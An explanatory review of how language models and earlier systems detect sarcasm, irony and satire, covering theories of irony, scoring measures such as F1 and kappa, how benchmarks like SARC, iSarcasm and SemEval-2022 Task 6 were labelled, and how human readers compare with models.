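# How well language models detect sarcasm, irony and satire

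## What are sarcasm, irony and satire, and how is detecting them scored?

In sarcasm, irony and satire, the literal meaning of the words differs from the writer's view and is often its opposite. Detecting them automatically is an old problem in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most of the work concerns short posts on social media. Much of the practical interest comes from sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of texts into favourable and unfavourable, because a sarcastic complaint can look exactly like praise.

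### The terms

Verbal irony is saying one thing while meaning another, often the opposite, and expecting the listener to notice. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) gives the example "I just love when you test my patience!!", which means that the writer dislikes it.

Sarcasm is verbal irony with a target that it mocks or criticises. A survey of writing styles, *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), contrasts two remarks. "What a clever idea!" is sarcastic when it follows a dull statement. "I now realize what a bad actor you are!", said to an actor who has just won an award, is also ironic, but it is a compliment.

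Linguists mostly treat sarcasm as a kind of irony but disagree about what sets it apart. Some of the work Zeng and Li review points to the intention to hurt, some to ridicule, and one experiment to the number of people targeted (one for sarcasm, many for irony). Computer scientists have mostly used the two words interchangeably. Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data*, attribute some of the problems with existing datasets to this lack of agreed definitions, which makes the datasets hard to merge.

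Situational irony is an outcome that sharply contradicts what anyone would expect, and it can occur without anyone saying anything. Examples include a lifeguard who needs rescuing from drowning and the burning fire station in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of research on generating humour and irony. Detection datasets can include this kind of irony too. SemEval-2018 Task 3, a competition in which research teams built irony detectors for the same set of tweets, had a separate class for it. *NTUA-SLP at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), by one of the competing teams, illustrates the class with a tweet reporting that an event technology session is having internet problems. The writer of that tweet means exactly what it says, so a post can be labelled "ironic" in a dataset and still be literal.

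Satire imitates a serious form, such as a news report, to ridicule its subject. An invented example is a sober agency story announcing that a ministry has hired forty consultants to find out why it spends so much on consultants. Researchers who label tweets use the word more loosely. *iSarcasm* (2019), which describes a dataset by Oprea and Magdy, applies "satire" to tweets that appear to support someone but contain disagreement and mockery. It reserves "irony" for tweets that contradict the facts without obviously criticising the person they address. *X-PuDu at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), which describes an entry in a later competition with the same category names, instead defines irony as something happening that is the opposite of what was expected. That definition describes situational irony, but the paper's example, "Wow Bdubs can bench press 150 kilometers", is a joke rather than an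 unexpected event.

An unreliable narrator is a first-person teller whose account the text gives readers reason to doubt, without the teller meaning to deceive. The narrator of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Tell-Tale Heart" insists that he is sane while explaining how carefully he went about killing an old man. He means every word; it is Poe who expects the reader to think otherwise. (Literary theorists, Wayne Booth and Per Krogh Hansen among them, have defined unreliability more closely.)

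Every measurement of sarcasm detection also depends on whether the sarcasm is intended or perceived. Intended sarcasm is reported by the person who wrote the words, while perceived sarcasm is judged by someone else. The two differ when readers miss sarcasm the writer intended or see it where the writer intended none.

### Irony and lying

A lie also clashes with the facts, but a liar hopes the listener won't notice the clash, while an ironist needs the listener to notice it.

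Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, wrote a set of short stories that show how the same sentence can be irony or a lie. In one, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera and often go off key, and people in the audience start to whisper and chuckle. Afterwards Amy says to Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." This is irony, because Cathy was there. In another version, Amy says the same sentence to the director, a strict man who may dismiss singers for their mistakes, and it is a lie. The singing was just as bad in both versions, but Amy's purpose changes with the listener.

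To tell the two apart, a listener has to work out what Amy wants the other person to believe. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". It is second-order when it concerns one person's thoughts about another's thoughts. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) discusses two proposals about what the listener must grasp. Winner and Leekam propose that the ironist, unlike a liar, wants the hearer to know that the statement is false. Sullivan and colleagues propose that the ironist knows that the hearer already knows the truth.

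The second proposal is too strict as a definition. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous imagine a diner who disliked the food at a restaurant and ironically tells a friend who admires the place that it was "really succulent". The friend does not share the diner's low opinion, but can still recognize the irony from a tone of voice or a facial expression. Shared knowledge makes irony easier to recognize, but the essential part is that the speaker wants it to be recognized.

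### Three accounts of how listeners understand irony

In another example from Guo and colleagues, an audience member leaves a disastrous opera debut and remarks, "What a brilliant performance." Three theories explain differently how the person standing next to the speaker understands the remark.

The oldest of them comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's lecture *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice treated conversation as cooperative, with people expecting one another to follow certain rules, or maxims. One group of maxims concerns quality, and its general rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives it, is "Try to make your contribution one that is true". Breaking a maxim quietly is liable to mislead people. Irony instead flouts a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that nobody could think the speaker is trying to mislead them. Grice's example is a man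 who says "X is a fine friend" to people who all know that X has just betrayed his secret to a business rival.

Applied to the opera, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The speaker has said that the performance was brilliant.
2. The speaker plainly does not believe this, and knows that the listener can tell.
3. Unless the remark is pointless, the speaker must be trying to get some other, closely related proposition across.
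4. The most obviously related proposition is the contradictory one, so the speaker means that the performance was not brilliant.

But the listener in the foyer also heard the performance, so being told that it was not brilliant tells them nothing new, and saying the opposite would be a needlessly roundabout way to give that opinion. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous make both objections, which go back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson. Some irony contains nothing false. After a bad lunch someone might ask, "Did you remember to get their business card?", and a question makes no claim for the listener to negate. A mother who looks into a filthy bedroom and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean" is telling the truth. Grice later recognised part of the problem. In a lecture that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous quote, he accepted that an ironic remark has to reflect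 a hostile judgement or a feeling such as contempt, which the four steps leave out.

The echoic account begins with that feeling. Sperber and Wilson (1981) first stated it in English in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*. They argue that an ironist echoes a thought that belongs to someone else, or to the ironist at an earlier time, to show what she thinks of it now. The thought might be a friend's promise that the debut would be brilliant, or just the hope with which anyone buys an opera ticket. The listener has to recognise the thought, see that the speaker is not putting it forward as her own, and pick up the scorn. The listener does not have to reverse the sentence, so the account can also explain the business card question, which echoes the earlier expectation that the restaurant would be worth a second visit.

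The account also explains something Grice's does not, which is why people blame by seeming to praise far more often than they praise by seeming to blame. Sperber and Wilson (1998) argue in *Irony and relevance* that speakers can always echo the general wish for things to go well, but can echo an expectation of failure only if a particular person held it. If John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, Mary can say "John was certainly knocked out early" to a friend who had predicted that. The irony doesn't work if nobody had expected or wanted John to lose.

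Some experiments also support the theory. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe a 1984 study by Jorgensen and colleagues in which a character who has found her way says "We are definitely lost!". Readers were more likely to take this as ironic if someone earlier in the story had said "We are getting lost!". A common complaint against the theory is that the source of the echo is often vague. The complaint has some merit, because if speakers can echo any general wish, there will almost always be something to echo. The tennis case is therefore better evidence, since it includes a remark that should fail under the theory and does.

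In *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig answered Sperber and Wilson with the pretence account, in which the ironist plays a part. The person in the foyer pretends to be somebody with no ear for music, talking to an audience that would believe it, and expects the real listener to recognise the pretence and enjoy being in on it. According to Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, the speaker mocks a thought in the echoic account, but in the pretence account mocks the act of saying such a thing and the people who would say or believe it.

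The two accounts give nearly the same result for the opera remark, and Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some scholars have found them impossible to tell apart and that others have combined them. They do seem to differ on the tennis match. On the pretence account, the speaker only has to play someone foolish enough to mean the remark. It is easy to imagine a fool who thinks that John lost early, so a pretence theorist needs another reason why the joke fails. Guo and colleagues have since written test stories for language models based on both accounts.

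### Why positive words mislead

The simplest kind of sentiment analysis looks up each word in a list that marks some words as positive and some as negative, then adds up the marks. It scores "What a brilliant performance" as positive because of the word "brilliant". The score is the same whether the performance was a triumph or a disaster, since the list contains no information about what happened on stage. This method can also mistake praise for criticism. *Sarcasm Detection* (Yaghoobian, Arabnia and Rasheed, 2021) gives the example "She always makes dry jokes!", which is negative on the surface but admiring in tone.

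One early fix was to look for a clash within the text. Riloff and colleagues, in a 2013 study reviewed by Yaghoobian and colleagues, searched for positive sentiment next to a negative situation, as in a tweet whose writer is "so pleased" that a vacuum cleaner woke her up. This method requires some knowledge of which situations people dislike. Van Hee and colleagues tried to supply it by labelling everyday events, such as going to the dentist, with the feelings people usually have about them, but their model did no better than the baseline.

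Often the text contains no clash. Yaghoobian and colleagues describe a glowing review of the vampire romance *Twilight* by someone who mostly reads and reviews Dostoevsky. Without the reviewer's history, the praise looks sincere. Other early systems relied on surface signs such as "wow" or "yay" at the start of a tweet. Such signs can become shortcuts, features that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the meaning being tested.

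### The kinds of model

Most detection now uses one of two families of language model. One is the encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns a text into a set of numbers that represent its content. A small added layer then turns those numbers into a label. Encoder models are small by current standards, and they can't assign the right labels without further training.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples of the task, such as several hundred tweets marked sarcastic or not. This training adjusts the model's internal settings until its labels match the given ones. The model then tends to be good at labelling posts like those it trained on.

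A generative model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, responds to a prompt with text. Researchers can fine-tune these models too, but more often they ask the model whether a post is sarcastic and read the reply.

Researchers prompt models in several ways. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no solved examples, so the model has to rely on what it already associates with the word "sarcastic". A few-shot prompt adds a handful of posts with the right answers. These examples mainly show the model what the dataset counts as sarcastic, and they leave its parameters unchanged.

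Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For the opera remark, the model might state what happened, then what the speaker must think of it, then its answer. Many recent models reason at length like this without being prompted to.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy, the share of posts that a model labels correctly, is the most natural score for sarcasm detection but a poor one, because sarcasm is rare in most samples of ordinary writing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are sarcastic. A program that labels every post "not sarcastic" gets 900 right, for an accuracy of 90%, without finding any of the sarcastic posts.

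A model that tries to detect sarcasm might flag 150 of the 1,000 posts. Of these, 60 are sarcastic (the hits) and 90 are not (the false alarms). It misses the other 40 sarcastic posts and correctly leaves 810 posts unflagged. Its accuracy is (60 + 810) / 1,000, or 87%, which is lower than that of the program that flags nothing.

Precision and recall look only at the class of interest. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are really sarcastic, here 60 / 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of sarcastic posts that the model flags, here 60 / 100, or 60%. A model can push either one up at the cost of the other, by flagging almost everything or almost nothing, so researchers usually combine them in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

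F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. Flagging all 1,000 posts as sarcastic would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. The program that never labels a post sarcastic has a recall of zero. Its precision is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as zero, and its F1 is also zero.

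Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes. For the non-sarcastic class, the working model has a precision of 810 / 850 and a recall of 810 / 900, so its F1 is 0.93. The model's macro F1 is therefore (0.48 + 0.93) / 2, or 0.70. One paper can report 0.48 for this model and another 0.70, and both may call the number "F1".

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers use it mostly to compare two human annotators, but it works equally well for comparing a model with an answer key. The example model agrees with the key on 87% of posts. It flags 15% of posts as sarcastic and the key labels 10% as sarcastic, so by chance the two would agree on "sarcastic" for 0.15 × 0.10 of posts and on "not sarcastic" for 0.85 × 0.90, a total of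 0.78. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41.

| Score | Never says "sarcastic" | 60 hits, 90 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Precision (sarcastic) | 0 by convention | 40% |
| Recall (sarcastic) | 0% | 60% |
| F1 (sarcastic) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |

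A weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common sarcasm is in the test set. If the same model is tested on 500 sarcastic posts and 500 others, and again catches 60% of the sarcastic posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it has 300 hits and 50 false alarms. Its precision rises to 86% and its F1 to 0.71, though the model has not improved. Flagging every post in this balanced set would give an F1 of 0.67 on the sarcastic class, or a macro F1 of 0.33.

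An experiment by Majer and colleagues shows why these details matter. They built balanced sets from the tweets of SemEval-2022 Task 6, whose writers had said which of their own posts were sarcastic. On sarcasm, BERTweet, an encoder model trained on tweets, reached an average F1 of 0.70 after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small generative model from 2024, scored 0.56 with a zero-shot prompt and 0.73 with two examples, and the even smaller Gemma-3-4B went from 0.37 to 0.73. No difference between any two models on the sarcasm task was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, although adding two examples seemed to help a great deal. The irony scores are even less reliable. RoBERTa averaged 0.39 over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the original test split has only 20 ironic tweets, so a single tweet changes recall by five percentage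 points.

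## How are sarcasm benchmarks built, and where do their labels come from?

A sarcasm benchmark is a collection of texts labeled for sarcasm. Researchers have taken the labels from tags that writers attach to their own posts, from outside readers' judgments, and from asking the writers directly. These methods often produce different labels for the same post, so a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

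### Hashtags

Twitter users sometimes add #sarcasm, #irony or #not to a tweet so that nobody takes it literally. Researchers can search for these tags, label every match as sarcastic and use random untagged tweets as non-sarcastic examples. This method, called distant supervision, produces large datasets cheaply because it needs no human readers. Oprea and Magdy reviewed earlier datasets in *iSarcasm* and found it to be by far the most common method.

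The tags writers add to their own tweets record only part of the sarcasm they intend. Most people who are being sarcastic don't tag it, so their tweets can end up in the "not sarcastic" class. Some writers also use the tag to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

Tagged sarcasm may also differ from untagged sarcasm. In *Signaling sarcasm*, Kunneman, Liebrecht and colleagues collected about 406,000 Dutch tweets with such hashtags and found that people who add the tag use fewer other signs of sarcasm. The tag seems to serve the same purpose as tone of voice or facial expression in conversation. If researchers then delete the tag so that models can't simply read it, the remaining words may contain fewer clues than untagged sarcasm would.

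Hand checks of tagged tweets have given very different results. Kunneman and colleagues judged about 90% of a sample to be sarcastic. Sykora, Elayan and Jackson (2020) checked 4,334 tweets in *A qualitative analysis of sarcasm, irony and related #hashtags on Twitter* and concluded that only 15% of those labelled sarcastic really were. Oprea and Magdy could still download 1,832 of the tweets that Riloff and colleagues collected in 2013. Annotators had accepted only 345 (42%) of the 831 tagged ones as sarcastic.

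Language, choice of tags and definition of sarcasm probably all contribute to the spread. What the annotators saw also matters. Riloff's annotators read the tweets with the tags removed. Since the writers had added those tags themselves, a tweet that the annotators rejected may still have been sarcastic, with too little in the text to show it.

### Reddit's "/s" marker

Reddit users mark a comment as sarcastic by ending it with "/s", short for an imaginary HTML tag that closes a sarcastic passage. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this marker to build SARC, the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus. It holds 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, of which 1.34 million carry the marker. The largest earlier collection they list had 130,000 sarcastic tweets.

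"A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm" tries to keep out wrongly labelled comments. It includes comments only from people who had used the sarcasm marker "/s" by the month of the comment, since anyone who doesn't know the marker will leave their sarcasm unmarked. It also drops every reply beneath a sarcastic comment, because people tend to answer sarcasm with more sarcasm and don't bother to mark it.

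Khodak and colleagues then read 500 comments marked "/s" and 500 unmarked comments in context. They put the false positives at 1%, but they counted a marked comment as false only if "/s" was part of the sentence instead of a label. The figure therefore doesn't mean that readers found the other 99% sarcastic.

Among the unmarked comments, 2% were clearly sarcastic, while only 0.25% of the whole corpus carries the marker. If the 2% holds throughout, SARC contains about 10.6 million unmarked sarcastic comments, roughly eight for every marked one. The estimate rests on ten sarcastic comments, so the real ratio could easily be half that or nearly double. Either way, if a model found every sarcastic comment in the full corpus, most of them would be scored as errors.

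The problem is much smaller in the balanced version of the task, where the model sees one sarcastic and one non-sarcastic reply to the same comment and has to pick the sarcastic one. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Khodak and colleagues also made a version with 17,000 conversations from the politics forum alone, because all their human evaluators knew enough about politics to understand the jokes.

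| Accuracy on SARC pairs | All forums | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Counting single words | 73.2% | 75.9% |
| Counting two-word phrases | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Average of five people | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 92.0% | 85.0% |

The people read the whole conversation and the programs were given only the two replies, but the program that counted two-word phrases came within seven points of the average person. Words such as "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" counted towards sarcasm, and ":)" and "lmao" counted against it. The majority vote did better on all forums than on politics, perhaps because five people together know about more subjects. With only 100 pairs to judge, the difference could also be luck. When the researchers kept the natural proportions of the politics comments, with 23% of replies sarcastic, the program that counted single words had an F1 of 0.27, against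 0.10 for random labels.

Many SARC comments also make little sense without the picture or article under discussion. To find comments that a reader could understand without that context, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, kept only those that had a reply and at least 100 characters. This left 679 of the 64,666 comments in the balanced test set.

### Outside annotators

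Human readers can label sarcasm that the writer didn't tag, so they are useful for sites where people don't usually tag it. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) describes one such dataset, Sarcasm Corpus V2, which has 9,400 posts from online debates. Sarcasm is common in these debates. The developers of the larger collection that the dataset draws on judged 12% of their examples to be sarcastic.

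Readers label perceived sarcasm, and they often lack the background that the writer's friends would have. Their own background also affects how they label. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets from Riloff's dataset that Americans had already labelled. The Indian annotators disagreed with the Americans more than annotators of the same nationality disagreed with each other.

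The irony competition described in *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018) used hashtags to find tweets and human readers to label them. The organisers collected 3,000 English tweets with #irony, #sarcasm or #not, posted by 2,676 people over about five weeks. Three linguistics students, none of them a native speaker of English, each labelled a third of the tweets. They judged 604 not ironic. To check that the labelling guidelines were clear, the organisers had several people label the same 100 tweets. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.72, which the organisers considered good.

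To balance the classes at 2,396 tweets each, the organisers added 1,792 non-ironic tweets by the same people from the same period. They then removed the hashtags and set aside a fifth of the tweets for testing, which left about 3,830 for training. They dropped test tweets that nobody could understand without more context, leaving 784 for testing, of which 40% were ironic.

Removing the hashtags can change a tweet's meaning. One of the organisers' examples of a non-ironic tweet is "Had no sleep and have got school now #not happy". Without "#not", it ends "now happy", and a reader who saw only that version would reasonably call it ironic.

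Task A asked whether a tweet was ironic. Forty-three teams entered, and the best official F1 on the ironic class was 0.705. One team had a system that scored 0.724, but only each team's last submission counted. Labelling every test tweet ironic would have given 0.57, and the organisers' word-counting program got 0.589. *THU NGN at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning system, which used a neural network that reads a tweet word by word and was trained to detect irony and guess the missing hashtag at the same time. Adding the hashtag task raised a single network's F1 from 0.651 to 0.660, and averaging ten networks helped more.

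Task B had four classes. Three were kinds of irony: verbal irony in which positive words carry a negative meaning (or the reverse), other verbal irony, and situational irony. The best of 31 teams scored a macro F1 of 0.507.

| Class | Tweets in the corpus | F1 of the winner | Best F1 of any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ironic | 2,396 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Irony by clash | 1,728 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Situational irony | 401 | 0.376 | 0.460 |
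| Other verbal irony | 267 | 0.114 | 0.233 |

"Other verbal irony" was the hardest and rarest class, and Van Hee and colleagues note that its examples were varied. Situational irony was the next hardest. One example of other verbal irony reads "Human brains disappear every day. Some of them have never even appeared." It contains no praise meant as blame or blame meant as praise, so a system that looks for a clash of sentiment has nothing to detect. All these systems predate the use of BERT and similar encoder models.

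### Asking the authors

Oprea and Magdy built *iSarcasm* because neither tags nor readers' judgments reliably show what the writer meant. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. Each person also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could post something just for the survey, and the researchers threw out responses that took less than three minutes.

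The explanations reveal sarcasm that a stranger could easily miss. One tweet thanks a writer for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings", but according to its author, the writer had berated them at a book signing.

None of the tweets in *iSarcasm* has a hashtag such as #sarcasm, so a hashtag search would have missed them all. The final dataset has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets.

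A linguist checked each tweet submitted as sarcastic and excluded those with an unclear or unconvincing explanation. This check and other quality controls removed 459 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets, but only one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic ones. The sarcastic class therefore leans towards tweets whose sarcasm an outsider could accept after reading an explanation. People asked for "sarcasm" also evidently understood the word broadly, because the linguist classed only 324 of the remaining 777 tweets as sarcasm in the narrow sense. Another 245 were irony without an obvious victim, and the rest were satire, exaggeration, understatement and rhetorical questions.

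Oprea and Magdy tested how well readers recover an author's intention by having three people label each test tweet and taking the majority view. The readers recognised 61 of 87 sarcastic tweets but also labelled as sarcastic 50 tweets that were meant sincerely, giving a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.616. They were strangers who saw each tweet on its own, and the author's followers would presumably do better.

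Models did much worse. The researchers took systems that had led on earlier datasets, checked that their own copies matched the published scores, and tested them on the new tweets. The best, MIARN, had an F1 of 0.364, compared with 0.874 on a set of tweets labelled by hashtag. A simpler version of the network with which Wu and colleagues won Task A in 2018 fell from 0.666 on the competition's tweets to 0.318 on the new ones.

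Part of that fall comes from the smaller share of sarcastic tweets in the *iSarcasm* test set, about 19%. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would give an F1 of only 0.32 there, against 0.57 on the 2018 test set. Even so, Wu's network did no better than this baseline on *iSarcasm*, and MIARN did only slightly better, while the readers' 0.616 was far above it. Oprea and Magdy suspect that the earlier datasets were biased or contained mostly obvious sarcasm. The small size of *iSarcasm* may also have hurt the models.

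Shmueli and colleagues took labels from conversations by searching for replies such as "I was being sarcastic" and labelling the same person's earlier post as sarcastic. These labels also come from the post's author, but people mostly write such replies after someone has misunderstood them, so the method tends to collect confusing posts.

### SemEval-2022 Task 6

Two years after *iSarcasm* appeared at a conference, its creators helped to turn the method into a competition, also known as iSarcasmEval. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, describe three subtasks, which drew 60 teams:

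- Subtask A, in English and Arabic, was to decide whether a text is sarcastic.
- Subtask B, in English only, was to assign a text to any of six categories: sarcasm, irony, satire, understatement, overstatement and rhetorical question.
- Subtask C, in both languages, was to pick the sarcastic text out of a pair, where the other text was the author's own plain rephrasing.

The English training set had 3,468 tweets, 867 of them sarcastic, plus a rephrasing of each sarcastic tweet. The Arabic set had 3,103 texts, 745 of them sarcastic. In each language, the test set for subtask A had 1,400 texts, 200 of them sarcastic, and subtask C used 200 pairs.

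The organisers collected the English and Arabic data differently. The English training tweets were old posts, as in *iSarcasm*. When the organisers asked Arabic speakers for old tweets, the quality was poor, so they had people write something sarcastic on the spot and hired native speakers to check and improve the results. The non-sarcastic Arabic texts came from an older dataset, where all the annotators had agreed that they were not sarcastic. The Arabic sarcastic labels therefore reflect what writers intended, while the non-sarcastic labels reflect what readers perceived.

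This mixture may have given models an unintended clue. Only 82 of the 2,035 texts in Modern Standard Arabic are sarcastic, compared with 827 of the 2,072 in the Egyptian and neighbouring dialects, so the label is strongly correlated with the dialect. El Mahdaouy, El Mekki and colleagues (2022), who won the Arabic part of subtask A, gave their models the name of the dialect along with the text (*CS-UM6P at SemEval-2022 Task 6*).

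| Subtask | Measure | Winner | Organisers' BERT-type baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, English | F1, sarcastic class | 0.605 | 0.348 |
| A, Arabic | F1, sarcastic class | 0.563 | 0.480 |
| B, English | Macro F1 | 0.163 | 0.043 |
| C, English | Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.765 |
| C, Arabic | Accuracy | 0.930 | 0.800 |

The English winner's score of 0.605 is close to the 0.616 of the human readers of *iSarcasm*, but the texts were different. For the 2022 test set, the organisers had people write new English texts because the survey platform had restricted the collection of participants' own tweets. Sarcasm was also rarer in this set, at 14%. The annotator labelled a larger share of the sarcastic texts as satire, 49 of 200 in the test set compared with 25 of 867 in the training set.

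That shift is one reason scores on subtask B were so low. Another is that macro F1 gives every category equal weight, even though understatement had only ten training examples and one test example. The winning team scored 0.48 on sarcasm and zero on understatement. The categories also overlap. In *IISERB Brains at SemEval 2022 Task 6*, Shekhawat, Kumar and colleagues (2022) counted 86 training tweets labelled as both sarcasm and rhetorical question. The organisers suggest that errors in the category labels, which came from an annotator rather than the tweets' authors, may account for some of the low scores.

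Several teams added older datasets to make up for the small training set, and their results showed how poorly different kinds of label mix. *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022) found that every addition, including a set of news headlines, made its model worse, and attributed this to differences in how the datasets were collected and labelled. *X-PuDu at SemEval-2022 Task 6*, whose system came second in English, also found no benefit. In 2018, too, the best system that used extra data scored ten points below the best system without it. However, the winning team in English in 2022 did add other datasets, including *iSarcasm* and the 2018 irony tweets, and the third-placed team first trained its model on Shmueli's reply-based labels. These two systems differed from the others in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much the extra data helped them.

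Nearly all the leading entries were fine-tuned encoder models, so the scores reflect the models of that period. Researchers have since used the same data to test large generative models. *SarcasmBench* (2024), for example, uses six datasets, including Riloff's tweets and the data from both SemEval competitions.

### Why choosing from a pair is easier

One pair in subtask C consists of "Trying to know all this history tonight is gonna kill me" and a rephrasing that calls the same task "a challenge". Both sentences have the same author, subject and situation, so a model can find the sarcastic one by picking the one that exaggerates. This is easier than classifying the first sentence alone, which requires judging whether "kill me" is unusual enough to count as sarcasm.

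Subtask C also needs no cut-off, because the model compares two texts. For example, a model might give the sarcastic tweet a 30% chance of being sarcastic and the rephrasing a 10% chance. With a 50% cut-off, it would wrongly label the tweet "not sarcastic" in subtask A, but it would still choose correctly in subtask C. A model can therefore underestimate sarcasm throughout and still get every pair right, as long as it ranks the sarcastic text higher.

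In the competition, a team from Dalian University of Technology won the Arabic part of subtask C by running its subtask A model on both texts in each pair and choosing the one with the higher probability of sarcasm. Its accuracy was 93%, although the same model had an F1 of only 0.461 on single texts. The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half the pairs right and sarcastic texts are rare in subtask A. Shekhawat and colleagues took a similar approach to the English pairs, running two single-tweet models side by side, but reached only 62% accuracy.

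Some of the success on pairs may also come from features of the rephrasings that have little to do with sarcasm. In *iSarcasm*, where people wrote the rephrasings in the same way, rephrasings average 14 words and tweets about 20, so a model could gain some accuracy just by choosing the longer text. El Mahdaouy and colleagues trained their models with and without the rephrasings. Including them raised the best accuracy on Arabic pairs from 69% to 85%, but on English pairs only from 69% to 71%. The Arabic models had apparently learned, at least in part, to recognize rephrasings.

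## Do people agree about what is sarcastic?

Readers often disagree with writers, and with each other, about what is sarcastic. A model's score on a sarcasm test therefore means little without human scores on the same test for comparison.

### How strangers do on the same posts

*Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) compared human readers with the winning system in each subtask of SemEval-2022 Task 6. The test sets contained sarcastic texts supplied by the people who wrote them. Five native speakers who had passed a short test on obvious cases judged each text. The researchers scored the readers individually and by majority vote.

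| Task | One reader | Vote of five | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single texts, English (F1, sarcastic class) | 0.523 | 0.613 | 0.605 |
| Single texts, Arabic (F1, sarcastic class) | 0.525 | 0.665 | 0.563 |
| Pairs, English (accuracy) | 0.819 | 0.970 | 0.870 |
| Pairs, Arabic (accuracy) | 0.909 | 0.935 | 0.930 |

On every task, the best system did better than a single reader but worse than a vote of five readers. On single English texts the five readers' lead was tiny, and their score of 0.613 is almost the same as the 0.616 that readers reached on *iSarcasm*. The vote is arguably the fairer comparison there, because the winning system also combined several models, though people normally read posts alone.

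The nearly equal English scores hide very different errors.

| Errors on single texts | Vote of five | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English: sarcastic texts missed, of 200 | 39 | 72 |
| English: false alarms, of 1,200 | 164 | 95 |
| Arabic: sarcastic texts missed, of 200 | 50 | 24 |
| Arabic: false alarms, of 1,200 | 101 | 249 |

In English, the readers were more likely than the system to call a text sarcastic. Abu Farha and colleagues write that people did better on both sarcastic and non-sarcastic English texts, but their own counts show that the readers had more false alarms than the system. In Arabic, the system labelled too many texts sarcastic.

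These differences matter because only one text in seven was sarcastic here. If half the texts had been sarcastic and everyone had kept the same error rates, the English readers would have had an F1 of 0.83 and the system 0.74. In Arabic, the system would have scored slightly higher than the readers, with 0.84 to their 0.82. A model can therefore detect sarcasm as well as people do on one test set but not on another, even if their error rates stay the same.

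Some of the sarcastic posts that only the readers recognised contain a typing error or an idiom, such as "if you listen carefully, you can hear me not carig" and "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart". The system also mistook a football fan's sincere delight that West Ham had beaten Chelsea for sarcasm. Readers who know how fans feel about rival clubs would easily recognise the delight as sincere.

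The system correctly labeled "Wow, work is just so rewarding and fulfilling right now" as sarcastic, while most readers took it at face value. Nothing in the post shows which reading is right. Abu Farha and colleagues suggest that such systems learn to associate very positive wording with sarcasm. That association works here, but it would also explain why the system wrongly labeled "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" as sarcastic, a mistake the readers made too.

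Some labels also look wrong. One writer marked this post as not sarcastic: "Today, I lost a follower because I said I was unwell. Dontcha love Twitter." The readers and the system both classified it as sarcastic, and Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that this was correct.

### When speakers and observers disagree

Tweets usually come with a sarcasm label from the writer or from readers, but seldom both. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected both for the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which they also used to test how well detectors transfer between datasets. They asked 188 people to imagine talking to a man called Steve, who is often silly or annoying, and to type a reply in each of 32 or 40 situations. Participants learned only after finishing that they had to rate their own sarcasm, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely),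 so the task didn't push them to be sarcastic. Another 872 people then rated the replies, with four to six people rating each one.

Speakers labeled 31% of the replies as sarcastic, and observers labeled 34%. The observers agreed with one another only moderately. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 in the first round of collection and 0.56 in the second.

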